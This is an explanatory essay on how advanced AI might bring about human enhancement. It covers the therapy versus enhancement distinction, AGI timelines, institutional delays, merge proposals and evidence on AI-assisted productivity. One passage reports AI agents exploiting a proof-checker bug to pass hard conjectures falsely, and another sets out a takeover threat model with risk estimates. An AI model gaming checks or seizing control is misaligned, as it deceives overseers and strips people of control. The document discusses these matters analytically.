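# Human Enhancement as a Consequence of Advanced AI: Mechanisms and Plausible Timelines

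## What counts as human enhancement, and how could AI bring it about?

Human enhancement is a change to a person's body, mind or equipment that raises abilities or lifespan beyond what is normal for healthy people. Therapy restores normal health or function. Most people would call a pill therapy if it restored an old man's faded memory to what it was at forty, but the same pill is enhancement if it gives a healthy student a better memory than she has ever had. Many people who expect very capable artificial intelligence (AI) also expect it to enhance humans far more than such a pill would, with longer lives, better minds, edited genes, brain implants and perhaps minds that run on computers. Whether AI progress leads to enhancement, and how soon, depends in part on what counts as enhancement and how AI could cause it.

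ISRIB, a small molecule tested in mice, is a rough counterpart to the pill. It blocks the integrated stress response, a reaction in which cells under strain make less protein. *Small molecule cognitive enhancer reverses age-related memory decline in mice* (2020) reports that the drug reversed spatial memory deficits in old mice and improved their working memory. *Pharmacological brake-release of mRNA translation enhances cognitive memory* (2013) describes an earlier test in ordinary mice, which are closer to the student's case. Researchers trained the mice in a water maze, where they had to use visual cues to find a platform hidden under the surface, and kept the training weak so that any improvement would show. After five days the treated mice found the platform in about 16 seconds and the untreated ones in about 68. The benefit to healthy animals is less certain than the benefit to old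 ones, however. In *A small molecule targeting protein translation does not rescue spatial learning*, Johnson and Kang (2016) found no significant gain in normal mice or in mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease, though one group showed a trend towards better memory.

### Why ageing blurs the line

Philosophers usually define enhancement by its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition, a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Whether a technology counts as enhancement therefore depends on why it is used. Surgery that strengthens a cyclist's ankle is treatment if it repairs an injury, but enhancement if it is meant to improve race performance.

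That works well enough for ankles. Now suppose the old man has no dementia, only the ordinary forgetfulness of his age, which is the condition the 2020 mouse study had in view. The encyclopedia entry describes three ways of drawing the line, and they disagree about him:

- On a disease-based account, treatment needs a diagnosable malady. He has none, so the pill enhances him.
- On a normal-function account, health means doing what people of similar age and sex can do. He already does, so the pill again enhances him, unless the doctor takes his own earlier memory as the baseline.
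- On a professional account, treatment is whatever the standards of medicine endorse. The answer can then change when doctors change their minds, and they have a long record of turning new problems into medical ones.

Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, make the same point with an 80-year-old who regains the stamina, eyesight and reaction time of his twenties, which seems as natural to call therapy as enhancement. A drug that slowed ageing would be just as hard to classify, since it could count as an enhancement of healthy lifespan or as preventive medicine, much as a vaccine can. They also doubt that "normal" has a clear meaning. If a neurological disease lowers someone's intelligence from two standard deviations above the average to one above, curing it is therapy, even though the patient is already above average. Raising another person from two standard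 deviations below the average to one below would be enhancement, but that person would still score lower than most people.

Bostrom and Roache conclude that the distinction between therapy and enhancement is a problem only for those who base a moral or practical rule on it. The distinction still matters for timing, because health professions and insurers do base rules on it, and those rules affect who gets a treatment and when. Longer lifespan is easier to classify, because a treatment that let people live well past the ages healthy people now reach would be an enhancement, even if everything it repaired looked like a defect.

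### Biological, cognitive and technological enhancement

Biological enhancement changes the body's cells, genes or chemistry. Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, describes doping in sport and cosmetic surgery as perhaps the best-established examples. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention or reasoning, as the pill does for the student. Technological enhancement supplies an ability through a device. A powered wheelchair already does this in a small way, since it can keep going for longer than anyone can walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks, half seriously, whether designers should make it stop at the distance where a walking person would tire.

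The kinds overlap because "cognitive" refers to the ability that improves, while the other two refer to the means of improving it. A memory implant, for example, would be both cognitive and technological.

Much of the ethical literature leaves out equipment and counts only changes to bodies and brains as enhancement. Bostrom and Roache explain that without some requirement that the change be internal, every tool is an enhancement. Their examples run from laser eye surgery to contact lenses, glasses, software that enlarges text, and finally a personal assistant who does the paperwork. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, but the gains differ in kind. An AI assistant makes a person more capable while it is at hand, whereas an edited gene stays for life.

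### What AGI and superintelligence mean

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many of those tasks, as current models already are on some.

They define superintelligence (ASI) as an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every cognitive task. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a lower bar, requiring only an intellect that vastly outperforms the best individual human brains in practically every field. Claims that "superintelligence" will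 end ageing may therefore refer to machines with rather different abilities.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, meets neither definition because it excels in only one domain. It is still useful to biologists, so some of AI's effect on medicine can come before AGI.

As of December 2026, AI systems have solved open research problems in mathematics and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues also list the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and teams of AI agents that propose and rank new uses for existing drugs.

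### The direct and the indirect route

AI could enhance people directly, as a tool they use or as part of a wearable or implanted device. It could also enhance them indirectly, by speeding up the research that produces treatments such as drugs or gene edits. These treatments may not contain any AI themselves.

The direct route complicates the definitions above. Genewein and colleagues observe that people can do more with better technology and education, so "human level" keeps changing. In the extreme case, humans could always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it. The researchers avoid this problem by measuring AGI against today's humans and superintelligence against experts with 2010 tools.

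Bostrom describes the indirect route plainly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argues that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would speed up progress in every other field. Any technology that people can already foresee would probably arrive quickly. His examples include ending ageing and disease, fine control of mood and motivation, and uploading, which means scanning a particular brain and running the same structures on a computer with memory and personality intact. A superintelligence could also, he writes, help people raise their own intellectual and emotional capacities.

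The argument depends on its middle step, that better research would make these technologies arrive quickly. That step holds only to the extent that the delay comes from a shortage of good thinking, rather than from slow experiments or facts of biology that no amount of thought can change. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, write that even AI far beyond human level would not be certain to cure ageing or upload brains.

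A person can start using an AI assistant on the day it is released. An AI-controlled implant also belongs to the direct route, but it requires surgery, so like other medical treatments it can't be adopted as quickly. The two routes also reinforce each other, since a capable assistant already makes a biologist more productive.

### The waits between capable AI and a changed person

For anything that enters the body, several things have to happen after the headline about a new AI system and before anyone is different:

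1. The AI must exist, and the people who need it must be able to use it. Price is part of this. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.
2. The AI must help find something that works, such as a molecule, a genetic change or a better electrode.
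3. Researchers must test it in people, usually in a series of clinical trials.
4. Someone must manufacture it, regulators must permit it, and a patient, insurer or state must pay.

Editing embryos adds a further delay that faster research does not shorten, because a child born with an edited gene takes about two decades to become an adult with the intended ability.

The waits can overlap. Drug discovery can proceed before AGI arrives, and a factory can be built during a trial, so the total time depends on how much the waits overlap as well as how long each one lasts.

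Most enhancements will first appear as therapies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. It gives the example of a general cognitive enhancer, which regulators would probably approve only for patients with neurological disease. People with ordinary age-related decline would then want it "off-label", for a purpose the approval does not cover. One exception is a form of non-invasive brain stimulation that researchers developed on healthy volunteers, to see whether it increased creativity, and only later applied to therapy.

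This can bring enhancement sooner, because a healthy student can use a drug approved for an illness without waiting for regulators to accept enhancement as a goal. It can also slow adoption, because trials in sick people may reveal little about what the drug does in a healthy brain, where there is no deficit to repair and side effects are harder to justify. Insurers can also decline to pay for a use that treats no illness, which limits early enhancements to people who can afford them.

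### Where the idea came from

The argument's central mechanism comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design still better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good wrote little about changing people. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, which is a hope for the species rather than for individuals. Before such a machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together.

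*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four paths to superhuman intelligence, two of which involved enhancing people. One was computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman, and the other was biological improvement of the intellect. Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", his name for extending human minds with networks and interfaces, was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI. In his view, a link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, but a high-bandwidth connection in addition to the brain's existing pathways looked far harder. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and held that in the best outcome immortality would be achievable.

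Ray Kurzweil gave dates for these possibilities. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence within 25 years and then merge with it, as tiny robots in the body and brain lengthened life and strengthened thought. He predicted the full transformation for 2045, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, and kept that date in his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew attention to the danger. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises the book as exploring the future of AI and related technologies and the risks they may pose to civilisation.

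Most of this writing jumped straight to superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (Batin, Turchin and colleagues, 2017) also covers the earlier steps, matching stages of AI to stages of life extension. Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, would find measurable signs of ageing and combinations of drugs that slow it. AGI would join with people through brain-computer interfaces, built-in medical assistants and devices inside the body. Superintelligence might upload minds or build new bodies. Work on the first stage is well under way. Wilczok (2025) reviews the use of AI to find markers of ageing and to build "ageing clocks", which estimate how far a body has aged. These are advances in research tools and do not themselves extend life.

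Batin and colleagues argued that if AGI came within two decades of their paper, most people now alive could use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely. If it came only towards the end of the century, most would need earlier, more modest treatments to survive until then. They also warned that new AI takes a long time to reach medical use. Their scheme treats AGI as a separate stage, but they follow Bostrom in expecting that stage to be brief, because an AI able to improve itself would soon surpass human level.

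## Is human-level AI an endpoint or a stage on the way to changed humans?

The expectation that very capable AI will change human beings rests on a chain of four claims:

1. AI progress does not stop at human level.
2. AI beyond human level speeds up technology in general.
3. Some of that technology can alter human bodies and minds.
4. People want to use it and are able to.

If all four claims are true, human-level AI is a stage that leads to human enhancement. But someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

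A reader could accept every claim in this chain and still expect the changes to take a century. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, draws a similar distinction, pointing out that the usual claims about imminent superintelligence each combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go.

### Does AI progress stop at human level?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum on which the human level is one point among many. They ground this in the Legg-Hutter score, which two members of the team, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It measures how well an agent does on average across every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

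Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task and its surroundings, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. A theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score, but real computers can only approximate it.

The formula doesn't limit scores to the human level. That doesn't mean higher scores are practical to reach, because crude approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing computing power for each small gain.

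The practical case rests on what digital minds can do that brains can't. An AI can read several books in seconds. With more computing power, it can think faster, follow more lines of thought at once and hold more in working memory. Its operators can move it to a better computer, copy it along with everything it has learned, and pass what one copy learns directly to the others. All these advantages grow as computers improve, while people benefit much less from faster computers.

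Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power, adjusted for efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar rises 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times, which multiplies to 11.25. Another ten years at the rounded rate would bring a 10-billion-fold increase. For every copy of an AI that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people. The trend may well not last that long, but they see four ways in which AI could move from human level to superintelligence:

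- Developers could keep building larger models with more data and computing power. Only this pathway has a past record to extrapolate from, and even here nobody knows how much ability each increase will buy.
- Researchers could find a better way of building AI than today's large neural networks. Breakthroughs of that sort are close to impossible to forecast.
- Many human-level AIs could work together, as people do in a company, and achieve more than any one of them.
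- AI could help to design better AI, as Good foresaw in 1965. The resulting loop might accelerate sharply or fizzle out.

They also list seven frictions that could slow progress. Developers could run out of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Neural networks might turn out to be the wrong approach, and research might get harder as fewer easy discoveries remain. AI that learned from human writing may be unable to form new concepts. Testers may be unable to measure abilities above their own, and governments or companies could slow development on purpose.

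Research does get harder over time. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training people takes years, but a company could start 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours or weeks. The extra copies would speed up only the thinking, since they would still have to wait for experiments.

The worry that AI may struggle to form new concepts is harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI can get past existing human concepts only by testing new ones against the physical world, the speed of experiments will limit its progress.

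Flawed measurement has already let AI agents cheat. In one reported experiment, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott.

The board game Go shows how briefly AI can stay at human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses Go to argue that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. It reports that within a year, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But the rules of Go settle who has won, and most research has no such clear test of success. Kapoor, Bommasani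 and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Genewein and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. Progress would stop exactly at human level only if several of the frictions became hard barriers. Even then, very large groups of human-level AIs would probably outperform human groups. The researchers work for a company that is trying to build such systems, but this part of their reasoning is hard to fault.

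A deliberate stop is different because people could choose where to put it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Genewein and colleagues warn that economic and military rivalry could override such limits.

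### Would smarter AI speed up technology in general?

The main argument that human-level AI is a stage on the way to changed humans comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This difference has little effect while AI's share of research is small, but once that share rivals the human share, total research effort starts to grow far faster than it ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, possibly including medicine that greatly extends healthy life.

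Many people who expect superintelligence think that either humanity will fail to align AI with the goals people intend it to pursue and permanently lose control, or it will succeed and the AI will solve every other problem. If they were right, human enhancement would need no separate argument, because an aligned superintelligence would provide it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that aligning a superintelligence would not solve every other problem. Whoever controls an aligned superintelligence could use it to seize power. New weapons could arrive before an aligned superintelligence exists to help deal with them. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins. The same reasoning applies to enhancement, because an AI's ability to design a drug against ageing does not determine who will receive it.

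MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most. Fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less, and people would hardly speed up at all. To show what this would feel like, they imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

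Genewein and colleagues likewise doubt that the arrival of AGI would be a single transformative event. They suggest a series of transformative changes, as AI brings breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology. Different enhancements, such as a drug that slows ageing and a brain implant worth having, could then arrive many years apart.

Some of this could happen even if AI never got past human level. If progress at the frontier stopped, today's abilities would still become cheap and widely available, a process Genewein and colleagues call "cognitive industrialization". Searches for new uses of existing drugs could become routine, including those that only a large laboratory can afford today. So a plateau would weaken the case for enhancement but not eliminate it.

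### Could the technology alter people?

Technology has already changed humans to a modest extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the last century's inventions includes oral contraceptives, which change how a healthy body works, and genetic engineering. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, can move a cursor with his mind. Arbaugh is paralysed, so his implant is therapy, but it shows that a device can read a person's intentions directly from the brain.

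How far such changes could go is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence might not cure ageing, upload brains, or build tiny robots that rearrange matter at will and structures that capture a star's energy. They argue that nobody can yet work out what a superintelligence could do, but they don't claim that any of these is impossible.

Some theoretical limits are firm but may matter little in practice. Provably perfect chess, for example, would take more computation than any machine will have, but programs play superbly by approximating. Often the only way to learn whether a problem has a good approximate solution is to look for one. We cannot know in advance whether ageing has one, however intelligent the machine that looks for it.

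### Institutions could set the pace

The best-known sceptical position takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They also expect AI to spread slowly through fields where mistakes endanger people, which include medicine.

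In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues restated the position with more emphasis on AI's power. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, some enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, cause the delay. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay but think the sceptics give up too early. They would next ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance through computer simulation or different regulation.

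Small procedural rules can cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring regulators to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A smarter AI would not have shortened that notice period, though a legislature could have.

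In a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen compared AI with electricity, which took the United States about 40 years to distribute well. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) expects AI to take less time than that, but much longer than the year or two some people at AI companies expect. He thinks people will eventually live a lot longer, but he doesn't believe AI will cure everything within a few years. He predicts that regulators will want tests on actual humans even when they more or less trust an AI's simulation.

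If this view is right, enhancement will still come, but later, since ordinary technological progress has already produced the contraceptive pill. The view most weakens forecasts with short deadlines. A forty-year delay could also mean that the treatment arrives too late for anyone who is already old.

### AI could take control from humans

The chain also depends on people still being able to decide what technology is for. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI from human feedback, thinks there is a high risk that they won't be. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world as humans do today. He said that anyone trying to stop them would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three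 years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

A few days later, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

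Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after an AI takeover. He says a takeover would more or less end human self-determination even if people survived. Survivors might still get longer lives or better bodies, but only if the AI systems in charge chose to provide them.

The chain needs a fifth claim, that humans stay in control. Genewein and colleagues assume this by supposing that researchers will solve alignment well enough, and they acknowledge that this is a big assumption. If the fifth claim had a 50% chance of being true, the 41% from the start of this section would fall to about 20%.

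These are one expert's judgements, and Christiano hopes the true risk is lower because governments may slow AI down. Kapoor and colleagues object more generally that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. If institutions and organisations slow AI's effects in general, they may also slow some of the routes to a takeover. But a takeover could still come well before new drugs reach most people, because the drugs must first pass clinical trials, while an AI could seize control without approval.

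### Does enhancement matter once machines are far ahead?

Musk and Altman have both suggested that people should merge with AI. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 and, according to Vance, thinks humans and machines will become one. Altman argued in a 2017 blog essay that a merge was probably the best outcome available. He used the word to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. His main concern was the conflict he expected if humans and AI remained separate species that both wanted to be dominant. Among critics of the idea, Torres (2026) warned in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that many people are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, "including humanity itself".

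Merging with computers looks like a weak way for humans to keep up with machines. An implant could speed up communication between a brain and a computer, but fast input and output is only one advantage of digital minds. The implant would not let a hospital copy its best surgeon overnight, or let the surgeon think a thousand times faster. The computer would also keep improving while the brain stayed much the same. Only a mind that ran on a computer would gain the other advantages.

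Even the wider channel might have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and give out so little information. Lawrence suggests that machines, which do not have this limit, may never need such models.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition of superintelligence, under which the AI performs practically as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. A person joined to such an AI would have no advantage over the AI by itself. Genewein and colleagues add that getting results people find worthwhile would still require humans. That role would not obviously require an implant.

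Altman's worry about conflict is separate, because shared interests could prevent conflict even if the human half of a merged system added no ability. But it is unclear how an implant would create shared interests, since carrying signals between a brain and an AI does not give the AI that person's goals.

Musk has lately described a future in which keeping up with AI matters less. He used to warn that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he is still concerned about AI safety but now says humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

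Most people want better bodies for reasons that have little to do with machines, such as avoiding dementia. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case of a world where machines do everything useful better than people can. Paid work would lose its point there, and so would many other activities. Someone who exercises to be fit, for instance, could take a pill instead. Pleasure, rich experience and activities pursued for their own sake would still be valuable. Enhancement could give people more of all of these through longer lives, sharper senses or a greater capacity for enjoyment.

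People also compete with one another, and would still do so if machines surpassed them. Cowen expects knowledge to earn less once AI systems know more than any professor, and looks, charisma and physical presence to earn more. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as before, and he writes less. He expects people to invest more in their appearance. This doesn't trouble him, since people today have far better dentistry and skin care than anyone in medieval Oxford and don't think themselves superficial for using them. If Cowen is right, advanced AI would make people gain less from improving their memory and more from improving their looks.

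Superior machines therefore weaken one motive for cognitive enhancement, the wish to stay useful at intellectual work. They weaken the case for longer and healthier lives much less. Cowen says he will see the extra leisure expected from AI only if AI also extends his life a lot, perhaps to 112.

### Would people refuse?

Many people say they would refuse a brain implant that improved their thinking. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed roughly 10,000 American adults on brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. It found that 78% would not want one. On widespread use, 56% thought it would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have moved since.

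Support in the same survey varied with the implant's purpose: 77% favoured brain implants that help paralysed people to move, and 64% favoured them for age-related mental decline. The second figure is especially relevant because ageing blurs the line between therapy and enhancement, and an implant approved for patients could later spread to healthy people. Many people also said that implants would be more acceptable if users could switch the effects off, or if no surgery were required. Part of the resistance is therefore to particular designs and may fade as the technology improves.

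Enhancement also doesn't need majority support. About 20% of respondents in Pew's survey said they would want the chip, which would be some 50 million American adults. Actual demand could be far smaller, since saying yes to a pollster is much easier than agreeing to brain surgery.

People who refuse enhancement might also come under pressure to accept it. Cowen thinks an 18-year-old today has to work hard at learning to use AI or risk falling behind, and a drug or implant that improved performance could create the same pressure. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar pressure on countries, because states that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, whether or not the technologies improve people's lives. They are writing about AI, but governments could want enhanced soldiers or scientists for the same reason. Some people would then accept enhancement without wanting it,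 which would still satisfy the last claim in the chain.

### Enhancing humans first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would reverse the order and enhance humans before building superintelligence. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger and others, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to its development, and they see biologically enhancing human intelligence as a promising way to use the time, because much smarter people would have a better chance of working out how to align a superintelligence. An enhanced person would still have a human brain and roughly human motives, whereas nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such motives.

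Timing is the obvious difficulty. Children enhanced as embryos would have to grow up and then train for several more years as researchers. Treatments for adults could work sooner, but scientists would first have to find some that raise intelligence substantially. The halt would have to last this whole time, during which it would provide nearly all the protection.

A halt might also slow the biological research it is supposed to make time for, since AI is becoming a research tool. How much it would slow that research depends on what the halt covers. Yudkowsky and Soares object to superintelligence, and a rule against building it could still allow specialised programs such as AlphaFold.

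Under this plan, nobody would build a superintelligence until enhanced researchers knew how to do so safely, so those researchers would not have to compete with one. If even greatly enhanced people thought far more slowly than machines, that would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep up with AI through enhancement, but it would matter less here. The plan does depend on every country that could build a superintelligence agreeing to wait. Genewein and colleagues call harmonised international rules on AI "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target".

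## Does using AI already make people more capable?

Most routes to human enhancement depend on treatments that nobody can buy yet, but AI assistants are already widely used. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite more than 900 million weekly users for OpenAI's ChatGPT alone.

To judge whether these people have become more capable, it helps to measure both what they can do with the tool and what they can do afterwards without it. One can improve while the other declines, as with a driver who reaches every address by satellite navigation but can no longer find the way alone.

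### Is a tool part of the person who uses it?

"The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes the best-known case for counting a tool as part of its user's mind. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. On their view, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside.

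Not every tool qualifies. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself, because he accepted them as true at the time. An AI assistant on a phone is about as easy to reach as the notebook, but it makes mistakes, so a sensible user checks its answers rather than trusting them automatically. Most of the answers are also new to the user, who can't have accepted them earlier.

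If an AI assistant does count as part of its user's mind, then whatever people can do with it is part of their own ability, and AI has already enhanced them. One objection is that a tool enhances nobody if someone else can take it away. Otto owns his notebook, while the user of an AI system rents it from a company that can raise the price, change the model or close the account. Clark and Chalmers answered a milder version of this objection by pointing out that brains are sometimes unavailable too, for instance during sleep, but biological memory doesn't depend on paying a company for access.

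The effect of losing an AI tool depends partly on whether there is a substitute. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a software company that retired one of its two AI coding tools in February 2026. Its developers kept using the other, though average spending on that tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Losing AI access would do the most harm to people who had lost their old skills while using it, and experiments can test for this loss of skill.

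### What people can do with AI

The largest studies are of programmers. He et al. followed 802 developers at one company, whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They measured output in pull requests, which are packages of proposed changes to a program. The average active developer made about 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, just over twice as many. The typical pull request also grew larger, so the developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

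Some of that increase may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but heavy use may partly result from having a lot of work to do.

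The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took on more of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that share is only a rough measure of quality.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through to finished software. They had data on more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Among those who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (the batches of changes that programmers save as they work) rose by 180%, and lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level. Yet these developers worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. New apps became more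 common in the big app stores, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time in total using new apps.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage of the work combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from their estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If both start at 1, doubling AI output raises the result by 21%. Even unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and release what the AI writes. Better AI could loosen this limit by taking over more of the later stages. So far, a programmer with AI can write far more code but is only modestly better at producing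 finished software.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. AI helped much less when doctors had to reason through written cases to reach a diagnosis. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People evidently gain a tool's capabilities only if they can recognise when its answer is better than their own. The opposite mistake, accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, is also common. In another trial Sánchez describes, wrong advice from an AI misled even doctors who had trained in its use.

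AI helps novices in biology a lot with computer-based problems but much less with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models available. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus without human guidance. In the AI group, 5.2% completed these core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, which is no real difference.

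The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Some of the trouble came from models suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which better models should fix. It is less clear that they would fix poor manual technique, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

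### What people can do afterwards

People may perform better with AI without becoming more capable themselves. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education. A gap remained when everyone did a follow-up exercise without AI.

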